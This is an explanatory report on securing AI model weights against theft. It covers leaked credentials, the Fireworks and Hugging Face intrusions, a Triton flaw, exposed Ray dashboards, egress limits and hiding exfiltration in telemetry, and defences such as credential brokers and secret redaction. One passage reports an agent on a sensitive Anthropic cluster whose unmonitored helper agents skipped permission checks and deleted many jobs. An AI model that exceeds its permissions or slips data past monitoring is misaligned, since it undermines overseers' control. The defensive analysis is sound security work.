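A credential that can't read the weights may still help an attacker get one that can. Cloud machines usually have their own identity, and a program running on one can request a temporary credential with that machine's rights. Someone who is only allowed to start jobs can therefore start one that reads every file the machine can read. On a machine that trains or serves a model, those files normally include the weights. Getting another credential can also be much simpler. Cursor's attacker used credentials from old traces to open tools that contained more credentials.

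Finally, the attacker has to read the weights and copy them out. Permission to read the storage may not be enough if the company encrypts the files and controls the decryption key separately. Size is less of an obstacle than it seems. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model would take

140 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes. A security team that notices an intruder within a day has reacted quickly by most standards, but it would be too late to stop this copy unless the network limited how much data could leave.

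| Leaked credential | What it normally allows | What an attacker still needs to copy weights |
|---|---|---|
| API key for a commercial model | Running the model | A different credential |
| Token for a private model repository | Downloading the files | Nothing, if it works from outside |
| Key to a bucket of checkpoints | Reading the files | Permission to decrypt them, if the company controls that separately |
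| Permission to submit jobs to a cluster | Running code on its machines | A machine that can read the weights, and a way to send them out |
| Employee's login for office software | Reading messages and documents | Another credential, perhaps from one of the messages |

A leaked credential leads to weights only if all four conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds for 30% of a company's leaked credentials, independently of the other conditions. Then only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the credentials lead to weights, but a thief with 100 of them has a 56% chance that at least one does. The 56% also assumes that the credentials are independent of one another, which is unrealistic because one company's credentials tend to follow the same rules. If those rules block access from outside, for example, all 100 fail.

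### Tokens that opened private models

An attacker can reach model weights in one step with the right leaked credential, and a leading AI company has leaked such a credential. In November 2025, Wiz, the cloud security company that found DeepSeek's open log database, published a study of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of promising private AI companies. It found that 65% of them had leaked secrets on GitHub that it could verify. A leaked Hugging Face token from one company, which Wiz did not name, gave access to about 1,000 private models.

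That token was in a deleted fork. Wiz had searched places that ordinary scans often skip, such as deleted forks, automated build logs and employees' personal repositories. The company that leaked the token had also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, which exposed training data for many of its private models. Wiz also found keys for LangSmith, which records runs of AI applications, and some of these keys let the holder manage an organization's account. A leaked key can therefore give an attacker access to a trace store, where they can look for more keys.

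The 65% figure is a poor measure of how many companies put their weights at risk, because it includes every kind of verified secret. The value of the 1,000 models is also unclear, since private repositories can hold abandoned experiments and small test models as well as a company's best work. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from alarming findings, but its example does show that a single forgotten token can expose private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either did not reach the company concerned or got no answer. The studies of revocation showed that a key like this can easily stay valid for months.

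A break-in at a company that hosts models could be worse than a leaked customer token, because the host's own services may have access to many customers' files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. According to the company, an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, but at publication it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. The disclosure is evidence that intruders can get credentials from a model host, but not that they took private weights.

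### The two intrusions at Fireworks

In October 2026, intruders reached model weights at Fireworks, the company whose key opened Cursor's bucket of traces. The weights belonged to customers, and Fireworks described them as incomplete. Fireworks has published two bulletins about the incident, on October 9 and November 9.

The earlier bulletin concerns misuse of Fireworks' internal credentials, which the company discovered on October 6. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder used them to read environment variables in some customers' evaluation jobs. These jobs run a model on test questions and grade the answers. They may need to call other services, so customers had stored API keys and tokens for those services with Fireworks. The intruder could use these keys and tokens to access services at several other companies.

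Uber had built a cloud environment for its vendor Fireworks, and on October 7 an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data there. Fireworks had begun containing its own intrusion the day before, but the credentials still worked at Uber. Uber's alerts did not go off, perhaps because the account was authorized to read the data. Uber cut the connection on October 9, when it received a warning. If a company gives a vendor similar access to model weights, an attacker with the vendor's credentials can read the weights too.

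On October 23, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security incident. According to the November bulletin, an intruder went through the provider to reach those machines on October 24 and ran an unauthorized workload, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data.

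Fireworks has not explained how the workload reached that data. Developers often need realistic data to test their software, so the machines may have held copies, as Together AI's test repository did. They may also have had permission to read customer files stored elsewhere. An intruder who gets into a machine can read any copies on it, but the company can still limit which files stored elsewhere that machine may read.

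The list of affected data grew between the two bulletins. In October, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. In November, it said intruders had reached billing records and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) adds that the intruders saw the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources. These details could help an intruder decide which model to look for, even though they are not secret in the way a password is.

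### What kind of weights, and from which intrusion?

Fireworks' description does not make clear whether "incomplete" means that training had not finished, which might still leave a usable model, or that some of a model's files were missing, which would make it unusable.

The files may also have been small. Companies often use services like Fireworks to adapt an open model to their own task, and a common method leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each layer and adds their product to the layer's weights *W*:

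*W′* = *W* + *BA*

For a layer with *d* inputs and *m* outputs, *W* has *d* × *m* weights, while *B* and *A* together have *r*(*d* + *m*), where *r* is a small number such as 16. With *r* = 16, the square layer of width 8,192 from the activation example needs about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million. For a whole Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the added matrices take up roughly 0.4 GB instead of 140 GB. A thief can download the original model legally and needs to steal only the 0.4 GB, which takes a few seconds to copy and would not stand out in a day's traffic. It is unknown whether the exposed files at Fireworks were of this kind.

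Some customers had no secret weights on Fireworks for an attacker to steal. Notion, for example, used Fireworks to run open-weight models in its product, and anyone can download these models.

Press accounts also differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. Claims Journal attributes the exposure to the early October intrusion. 杨 lists the weights among the stolen data without linking them to either date. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions datasets and other AI-related data only after describing the events of October 24. Claims Journal's account is the most explicit, but it doesn't rule out that the later intrusion also exposed weights.

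Knowing when the weights leaked would help other companies decide what to fix. If they leaked in early October, the misused internal credentials gave access to much more than the evaluation jobs, and tighter permissions might have protected the models. If they leaked on October 24, the problem was that someone on a development machine could access customers' models.

Fireworks also has not said how the intruder first got its internal credentials. They could have come from a log, a phishing message, an infected laptop or public code, so there is no basis for calling this a telemetry leak. Customers had deliberately stored the evaluation secrets to let their jobs run, so those were not debugging records either. Telemetry became involved later, when the attacker found credentials in Cursor's old traces.

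It is also uncertain whether the same people were responsible for all the incidents. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks had evidence linking a criminal group to the early October intrusion but did not say who was responsible for the later one. David notes that none of the public statements confirm that a single intrusion led to the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

### Why a thief may not want the weights

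Fireworks connects the attack to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Greig cites Google's security researchers, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day and as much as $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access. Some groups now specialize in breaking in and pass the access to others who sell it.

For such a group, a key that runs a model is often worth more than the model's weights. The key works immediately, on hardware the victim pays for. Someone who steals a large model's weights has to find many GPUs to run it, and may be stuck with an outdated model a few months later. This may be one reason reported thefts of AI credentials lead to large bills more often than to stolen models.

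A government or a competitor would have different priorities from ordinary criminals, because it could study stolen weights, remove the model's safeguards or train the model further. It could not do any of these fully with a key, which the owner may also revoke. A group that sells access to compromised systems could sell that access to a government or competitor. Past cases of LLMjacking are therefore better evidence of what ordinary criminals want than of what a leaked credential makes possible.

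Fireworks revoked credentials, removed excess permissions and isolated the affected systems. According to 杨, it also temporarily turned off self-service dataset uploads and downloads for customers, and moved some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. It found no evidence that prompts or replies had leaked from its inference service, which by default does not retain them. A provider can't protect weights by not retaining them, because it has to keep a customer's model for as long as it runs that model.

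### An error message that helped open a server

An attacker who takes over an inference server doesn't need a storage key to get the weights, because the server has already loaded them. In August 2025, Wiz described how an attacker without a password could take over Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, starting from an error message.

Triton's Python backend runs models written in Python and exchanges data with the main server through shared memory, which several programs on a machine can use. Each shared memory region has a long, random name. Wiz found that an unusually large request made the backend fail, and the error sent back to the caller contained the full name of the backend's private region.

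The name in the error message was useful to an attacker because Triton lets customers place their own inputs and outputs in shared memory to save time. A customer gives the server the name of a region, and the server reads from it or writes to it. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the customer, so an attacker could submit the leaked name and have the server read and change its own private memory. Wiz explained how an attacker could go from there to running any code on the server, and listed model theft among the possible results.

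NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07, and no known attack had used them when Wiz published its findings. An attacker had to send requests to the Triton server, so one that accepted requests only from a company's own applications was harder to reach.

Programmers include names like this in error messages to help with debugging. Revealing a name is normally safe because knowing it doesn't grant access. Here the name worked like a password, because anyone who knew it could use the memory region. The file path in vLLM's logs is less dangerous, because a reader still needs permission to open the folder. Secret scanners would probably miss both, since neither looks like a credential. The better fix is for the server to check who owns the memory, because engineers can't predict which seemingly harmless details an attacker could use to gain access through a flaw elsewhere.

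### Monitoring pages that accept commands

Ray is an open-source system that spreads AI work, such as training and inference, across many machines. Its dashboard is a web page where engineers monitor the machines and read the logs of running jobs. The same web service accepts new jobs, and for years it required no login, so anyone who could open the page could run code on the cluster.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, did not regard this as a flaw. It argued that Ray is meant to run other people's code and that operators should keep a cluster inside a network they trust. That design is reasonable for a closed network, but many operators exposed the dashboard to the internet, sometimes without knowing that it accepted jobs. Ray added an optional login token in late 2025.

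In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting open Ray clusters since at least September 2023. The machines held database passwords, private SSH keys and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack, and intruders could also reach the models the clusters were working on. Most of the activity Oligo described was cryptocurrency mining, which uses the GPUs but not the models. In November 2025, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray environments exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its earlier report. A scan from outside can't show how many of these belonged to companies with valuable models, and some may have been decoys set up by researchers.

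An open dashboard removes most of the steps between an outsider and the weights. An attacker can reach it from anywhere without a credential and start a job that runs with the cluster's own permissions. The only step left is to copy the weights out, and a cluster that can download software from the internet can often send files there too. With a leaky trace store, the attacker must first find a useful credential among millions of lines of text.

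### What Cathedral's agents did not reach

Later in October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post, reports that the flaws were in outside programs for administration and sales and that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

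Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. This included contact and account details of some customers, but not model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also said that it blocked the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

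The two sides disagree about much of the rest. Anthropic said that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the rules of its program for outside security researchers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Both companies have an interest in how serious the discovery sounds, Cathedral in playing it up and Anthropic in playing it down. Their accounts don't conflict about model weights, though, because Cathedral's reported findings are all business records.

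The most likely explanation is that Anthropic keeps its office software separate from the systems that hold its models. Sales and personnel programs don't need access to weights, so a login for those programs should not provide it. Anthropic also said in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorize access to model weights. Under such a rule, one stolen login is not enough to reach the weights, even if it belongs to an employee who works with the models.

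But the outcome is only weak evidence that the separation would stop a determined attacker. Cathedral's agents may never have tried to reach the weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within a day. They did reach Slack, where people often paste keys. A patient intruder would have searched the messages for credentials and tried each one. Separating office software from model storage works only if no valid storage credentials can be found in the office software.

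The comparison with Fireworks is also uneven because the starting points differ. At Anthropic, the agents entered through office software. At Fireworks, the intruders' starting points were credentials that could read customers' jobs and, later, machines that engineers used to develop AI systems. Both are much closer to models than office software is. They are also harder to separate from the weights, because jobs have to load models and engineers have to test changes on something realistic. A fairer test would have an intruder enter through one of Anthropic's own research machines.

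In two of these intrusions, attackers got in through a supplier, using business software at Anthropic and a cloud provider at Fireworks. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, called the connection of outside applications to corporate systems an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva. A company can rarely do without such suppliers, but it can decide which of its systems they connect to. That decision is especially important for monitoring vendors, because their software often has to run on the same machines as the models it monitors.

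## Could telemetry traffic carry weights out of a secure cluster?

An intruder who can already read a model's weights still has to send them out of the network. Developers try to make this transfer slow and easy to notice, which they can do because the files are so large. Telemetry works against this defense because AI companies produce an enormous amount of it around the clock and security staff expect to see it. No one is publicly known to have taken weights out this way, so estimates of the risk rely on arithmetic and on what developers have published about their networks.

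### How a limit on outgoing data protects weights

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a protected network. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the stricter safeguards that came with Claude Opus 4, describes such a limit for the environments that hold the company's weights. Anthropic called the limit preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. The company expects to lower it over time until copying a model unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had broken into much of the rest of the company.

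The time *t* that a copy takes depends on the size of the weights *S* and the rate *r* at which the intruder can send them:

*t* = *S* ÷ *r*

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB.

| Rate | Time for 1 TB | Time if the thief halves the size first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MB/s | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 58 days |

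A thief can halve the size by rounding each weight to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse but usually leaves it usable. Ordinary file compression saves much less, because trained weights contain little repetition. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic described model weights as "multi-terabyte". A 3 TB model would take almost a year to send at 100 kB/s.

An intruder also can't use all of a telemetry flow. If *u* is the share of the flow whose content the intruder controls, then

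*t* = *S* ÷ (*u* × *r*)

If a cluster sends out 1 MB/s of telemetry and the intruder controls a tenth of it, copying 1 TB takes 116 days, compared with 11.6 days if the intruder controlled all of it. A fixed format keeps *u* small because a record with room only for a machine's name, a time and a temperature can't hold much else, whereas a free-text log line can hold anything. Sampling (keeping only some of the records) lowers *r*. Storing telemetry inside the protected network lowers *r* much further, because only alarms and whatever staff look up from outside have to leave.

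A slow copy helps the defender only if somebody notices it before it ends. Okta overlooked an intruder's downloads for 14 days, and copying the 1 TB model at 1 MB/s would take 11.6 days. But the thief needs nearly the whole file, so a security team that catches the copy on the tenth day would still prevent most of the harm.

An incident at Anthropic shows that even drastic actions on a sensitive cluster can go unrecorded. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second such report, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent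 meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that slowly copied files would not have caused such an obvious disruption, but an egress limit would still have slowed it down, because the limit applies to all traffic, including traffic from unmonitored agents.

A developer can also work backward from the delay it wants. For copying 1 TB to take at least a year, the traffic an intruder could use must average less than 32 kB/s, or 16 kB/s if the intruder halves the size first. Anthropic's reports do not give its own limit. According to rud.is, the August report also withholds caveats on six of its ten main security controls and doesn't identify the six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limit has exceptions, or whether telemetry is one of them.

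### How much telemetry AI companies produce

OpenAI produces more than 9 petabytes of logs a day, according to *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software. An OpenAI engineer presented the case study in November 2025. A thief who sent a 1 TB model out through these logs over 30 days would add 33 GB a day, or about one part in 270,000, which is too little to see on a graph of total log volume.

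Normal changes in volume are far larger. ClickHouse (2025) reports in *Why OpenAI chose ClickHouse for petabyte-scale observability* that OpenAI's logs were growing by more than 20% a month, which would make them about nine times as large after a year. ClickHouse makes the database that OpenAI uses for its logs, the same kind that DeepSeek left open. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, so many people tried it that log volume rose by 50% overnight, which would have set off an alarm on sudden growth.

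OpenAI's engineers broke the volume down by service, cluster and container to find the source of the extra load. The same breakdown would make a theft easier to detect. An extra 33 GB a day is too small to notice in 9 petabytes, but it could stand out in the logs of one container that normally writes a few gigabytes.

The comparison with OpenAI's total also overstates the danger in one respect. The 9 petabytes come from the whole company, and many of the machines that write them probably hold no weights. The logs go into a platform that OpenAI runs itself, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether the log store is inside the same protected network as the weights. If it is, most of this traffic never crosses the boundary where an egress limit would apply.

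Some of OpenAI's monitoring involved outside companies. CNCF reports that OpenAI's machines ran software from the monitoring vendor Datadog alongside two open-source collectors, and that some programs sent their logs to two different stores because the company had grown so fast. OpenAI was bringing more of this work in-house to save money, which should also reduce the number of outside destinations. Anthropic reports that setting its egress limit had a side benefit, because the company first had to understand how data was leaving its systems. Duplicate streams like OpenAI's help explain why that was useful.

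Sampling can greatly reduce log traffic, as it does at the chatbot company Character.AI. ClickHouse's *Scaling observability at Character.AI* (2025) reports that the company generates about 300 trillion raw log lines, or 450 petabytes, a month. It keeps all errors and warnings, but only one in 10,000 routine messages from its main services and one in 100 from the others. That leaves about 50 billion entries a month. At the raw average of 1,500 bytes per line, these would total 75 TB a month, or about 29 MB/s.

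| Flow | Average rate | Time to move 1 TB if the entire flow carried weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all logs | 104 GB/s | 10 seconds |
| Character.AI, before sampling | 174 GB/s | 6 seconds |
| Character.AI, after sampling | About 29 MB/s | 10 hours |

Sampling cut the number of log entries by a factor of 6,000, but the remaining flow is about 900 times the 32 kB/s that would delay a theft by a year. Character.AI sends these logs to a database hosted by ClickHouse. Its engineers sampled to control costs and had no reason to aim for 32 kB/s. But with a gap this large, a developer that sends logs on this scale to an outside vendor could hardly rely on the size of its weights for protection.

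### Keeping the log store inside

Anthropic ruled out an outside log store to protect its model weights. *How Anthropic is using ClickHouse to scale observability for the AI era* (ClickHouse, 2025) quotes Maruth Goyal, an Anthropic engineer, who said the company monitors outgoing traffic from its clusters very aggressively because capable weights could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Goyal said, "No data should leave Anthropic's secure computing environment." Anthropic wanted the design of ClickHouse's hosted service, which stores data cheaply and grows with demand, but that service ran only in ClickHouse's own cloud. The two companies therefore built a custom version that Anthropic operates entirely by itself within its own infrastructure.

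ClickHouse calls this version "air-gapped", probably meaning that the database has no connection to ClickHouse, not that the whole cluster is offline. The term normally means cut off from all outside networks, but Anthropic was still building prototypes of air-gapped operations in October 2026, more than a year later.

ClickHouse does not say how much data Anthropic logs. With the telemetry store inside the cluster, the total matters much less, because a developer can collect petabytes there without raising the egress limit. The remaining egress is the traffic between the store and its users. Opening a dashboard transfers a few megabytes at most, so an unusually large export is easier to spot than in a continuous stream to a vendor.

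The arrangement keeps weights from leaving with the logs, but it does not protect credentials in the logs from an intruder who has gained access to the log store.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used guidance on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the research institute RAND. It sorts defenses by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, and says the report estimates how feasible each one is for different kinds of attackers.

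| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these organizations |

For the highest security level, Nevo and colleagues recommend physical limits on the bandwidth between the networks that hold weights and the outside world. A physical limit is harder to get around than a software setting, because an intruder who takes over the machine that enforces the setting can change it. The limited connection would also have to carry approved telemetry, so its designers need to decide early how much monitoring data has to leave.

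*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a later attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for actual data centers. It defines the level as security that could plausibly defeat attackers with state resources and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. It also argues that standards for AI data centers should account for researchers' productivity and allow for updates. Productivity matters for monitoring because researchers who can't see why a training run failed will look for another way to get the data out.

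A cluster's egress limit protects only the copies of the weights inside the cluster, so a thief who finds weights on a laptop doesn't have to get past it. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common.

### What developers and regulators require

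Anthropic's current safeguards don't reach RAND's upper levels. They cover criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or insiders who can already access the systems that process weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic says in the August 2026 report that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed to defend against nation-state attackers who have chains of previously unknown software flaws. It expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing sites with uneven security, and as its defenses against other ways of copying a model make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

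The February report lists ten controls on access to weights. Besides the egress limit, Anthropic blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, which also guards against stray copies like those debugging can create. Two other controls deal with leaked credentials. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks even if the credential is valid. An intruder already inside an approved network could still use a fresh credential for up to an hour.

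Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry once models could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone, arguing that a developer that paused to build stronger protections while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. The recommendation shows what security Anthropic thinks weights will need, but it is not evidence of how well anyone protects them now.

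Cutting the machines off from outside networks would almost entirely remove the problem of outgoing telemetry. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it expected powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, though the prototypes lacked physical security to match. It now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future", but has not described how engineers would monitor them.

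The roadmap also covers another approved flow, the text that a model sends to its users. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the company now digitally signs all its internal token traffic. So far, the signatures have caught one rare and harmless fault. An equally strong check would be difficult for telemetry because a developer can test a reply against the model that supposedly wrote it, but usually has no independent way to work out what a free-text log line should contain.

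Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out its own security controls for models that reach the "High" capability level.

Governments have begun to require such plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. Developers choose the measures, and the law's security clause does not mention logs, dumps or monitoring vendors. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps them show that they comply with the AI Act, also commit to protecting unreleased weights. The code lists limits on output rates as one way to make theft harder. One document can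 serve both sets of rules; METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53.

### Where logs and vendors appear in the guidance

Anthropic's security documents mostly describe logs as a way to detect theft. The 2025 and February 2026 reports both list central logging with automatic alerts as a protection. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included decoys, such as fake model weights, that would raise an alarm if an intruder accessed them. None of the listed controls covers memory dumps, although a full GPU memory dump can contain weights.

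Anthropic mentions monitoring vendors only indirectly. It names third-party services as a possible route for stolen data, and requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including audit logs. It also recommends that the industry centrally control third-party applications and software updates. A vendor's monitoring program would fall under both categories, but a security team working through the list could easily think of office software first.

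Anthropic also wants to expand its records to cover all its critical AI development by January 2027. The records would be complete and centralized, and AI systems would search them for signs of theft, sabotage or suspicious behavior by employees and models. This could close gaps like the one that hid the agent on the sensitive cluster, but it would also put the whole company's work in one place where an intruder could search it. The extra volume would not endanger the weights as long as the records stay inside the perimeter.

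### Secrets that are too small for a size limit

Egress limits do little to protect anything much smaller than a full model. At 100 kB/s, the slowest rate in the first table, Claude Code's 59.8 MB source map would take 10 minutes to send out. The 0.4 GB of added matrices that can turn a public 70-billion-parameter model into a company's private version would take a little over an hour, and a password would take no noticeable time.

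Training methods are similarly hard to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but RAND notes that these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through channels as narrow as a conversation or a visible screen. Telemetry can contain them too, since the settings of a training run and the matrix sizes in a profiler trace fit into a few kilobytes.

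## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Egress limits barely slow the theft of a password, so companies need other defences for credentials. They can keep a credential away from the agent, keep it out of telemetry and debugging data, restrict who receives that data, or make sure the credential no longer works by the time a thief tries it. Most of these measures also make an AI system harder to debug or supervise.

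### Credentials that the agent never receives

A credential broker holds credentials on behalf of agents. With one in place, the shop's agent would send its request to the order database without a token. A proxy on the network would check that this agent may read orders, add the token to the header and forward the request. Because the agent program would record the request before the proxy added the token, the trace would contain the order number and the database's address but no credential.

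Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, compares this design with two others:

| Design | What can end up in the agent's trace | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy adds the real key | No key for the service | Every call takes an extra network hop, and a proxy failure stops all agents |
| The broker obtains a short-lived token and gives it to the agent | A token that works for seconds or minutes | The service must be able to issue such tokens |
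| The broker gives the agent the real key and revokes it after the task | The real key | The key stays valid if revocation fails |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens as the main design, because the agent can then call services directly and the large cloud providers already issue such tokens. The agentgateway project (2026), which develops a proxy for agents, prefers the proxy and argues that a short-lived token is still a reusable secret held by an untrusted program. Both designs protect equally well against someone who steals the traces months later. The proxy is safer against a prompt injection that makes the agent send its token to an attacker immediately.

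Hartman's document is one person's proposal to an internet standards body, and it expired on September 30, 2026, but companies already use the idea. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic's managed agents, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as examples. Infisical sells a broker, and neither it nor Hartman measured how many leaks brokers prevent, so the case for brokers rests on how they work. That case is convincing for credentials that a program adds to web requests. It is weaker for the database passwords that Apiiro found in Claude Code's settings files, because a proxy must be able to parse the format of every service it handles, and databases often use their own formats.

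A broker can also make it easier to revoke a key that several systems depend on. When a company rotates a key in Infisical, the proxy starts using the new one within a minute.

Some products offer less separation between agents and keys than they advertise. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026) states that agent code never receives the real keys in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents. It also states that the agent receives credentials as environment variables. If those variables contain working keys, a script that prints its environment will put them in the trace.

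A broker also doesn't protect credentials that the agent finds elsewhere, such as in a configuration file. Hartman therefore recommends blocking direct connections between agents and the services behind the broker, and checking the services' own logs for calls that bypassed it. Even a perfect proxy cannot keep out a secret that arrives in a tool result, such as a new API key that the agent asked a service to create. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can still misuse whatever access the broker allows, even without seeing a key.

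The broker becomes a valuable target. Hartman cites an attack on LiteLLM in March 2026, separate from the logging bug described earlier, in which attackers published altered versions of the gateway's software that stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and model keys from the machines that ran them. Hartman says the wider campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman uses the case to argue for brokers, but it is also evidence against them, because a gateway that holds many companies' model keys is very similar to a broker. To reduce this risk, Hartman proposes splitting the broker so that the part that approves requests never touches a credential and the part that handles credentials never makes decisions.

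### Approving fields or removing patterns

A program can keep secrets out of its records with an allow-list of the fields it may record. The shop's list might include the tool's name, the duration, the order number and the result code. The program would leave out the header even if nobody would recognize its contents as a secret. Secrets can still get into the records if an approved field can hold arbitrary text, like LiteLLM's `guardrail_response`. An allow-list also leaves out anything that nobody expected to need, including free text that would help with debugging.

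Pattern-based redaction keeps the text and removes the parts that look like secrets. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes an example from a maker of monitoring software. Grafana's library runs inside the customer's application and checks records before it exports them. Developers have to turn the secret filter on. It looks for the formats of keys from companies such as AWS, GitHub, OpenAI and Stripe, as well as private keys, database connection strings and bearer tokens in Authorization headers. The shop's token would come out like this:

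| Stage | Tool argument |
|---|---|
| Before | `Authorization: Bearer k3v9…` |
| After | `Authorization: [REDACTED:bearer-token]` |

The filter detects this token by the words before it, so it also works for tokens with no familiar format. In tool arguments, tool results and system prompts, it also looks for assignments such as `PASSWORD=`. It does not apply this looser rule to the model's own text, where the rule would cause more false alarms.

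By default, Grafana's filter ignores what users type, to avoid damaging a query that someone pasted on purpose. It would miss credentials like those that security testers pasted into their prompts, but developers can turn on filtering for user messages too. Grafana's documentation is inconsistent about whether the filter checks the model's replies. According to one passage, it does. According to another, it doesn't, and sensitive data in a reply reaches the traces unchanged. A team that relies on the filter should test it with a fake key in a reply, including a streamed one, since LangSmith's redaction missed streamed text.

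Grafana also offers separate rules that change a request before it reaches the model. These rules leave any model reasoning in the request unchanged, because editing it would invalidate the provider's signature.

### How many secrets do detectors miss?

Researchers rate a secret detector by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets it finds.

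*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine detectors on 818 public code repositories containing 15,084 known secrets. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested newer versions of two of those detectors, and Mishra's own scanner, on 400 generated credentials and 700 harmless lines.

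| Test material | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 818 repositories (2023) | GitHub's scanner | 75% | 52% or less |
| 818 repositories (2023) | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| 818 repositories (2023) | SpectralOps | 25% or less | 67% |
| 818 repositories (2023) | TruffleHog | 25% or less | 52% |
| Generated lines (2026) | Gitleaks | 100% | 80% or 90% |
| Generated lines (2026) | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |
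| Generated lines (2026) | Mishra's scanner | 96% | 100% |

If a trace store contained 1,000 secrets and Gitleaks performed as it did in 2023, it would find 880 of them, miss 120 and flag about 1,030 harmless strings. The Cursor case showed that a thief needs far fewer than 120. For an alert system, the false alarms are the bigger problem, because staff stop reading the alerts. They matter less in a redaction filter, where each one only masks a harmless string, so it makes sense to set the filter more aggressively than a scanner that sends alerts.

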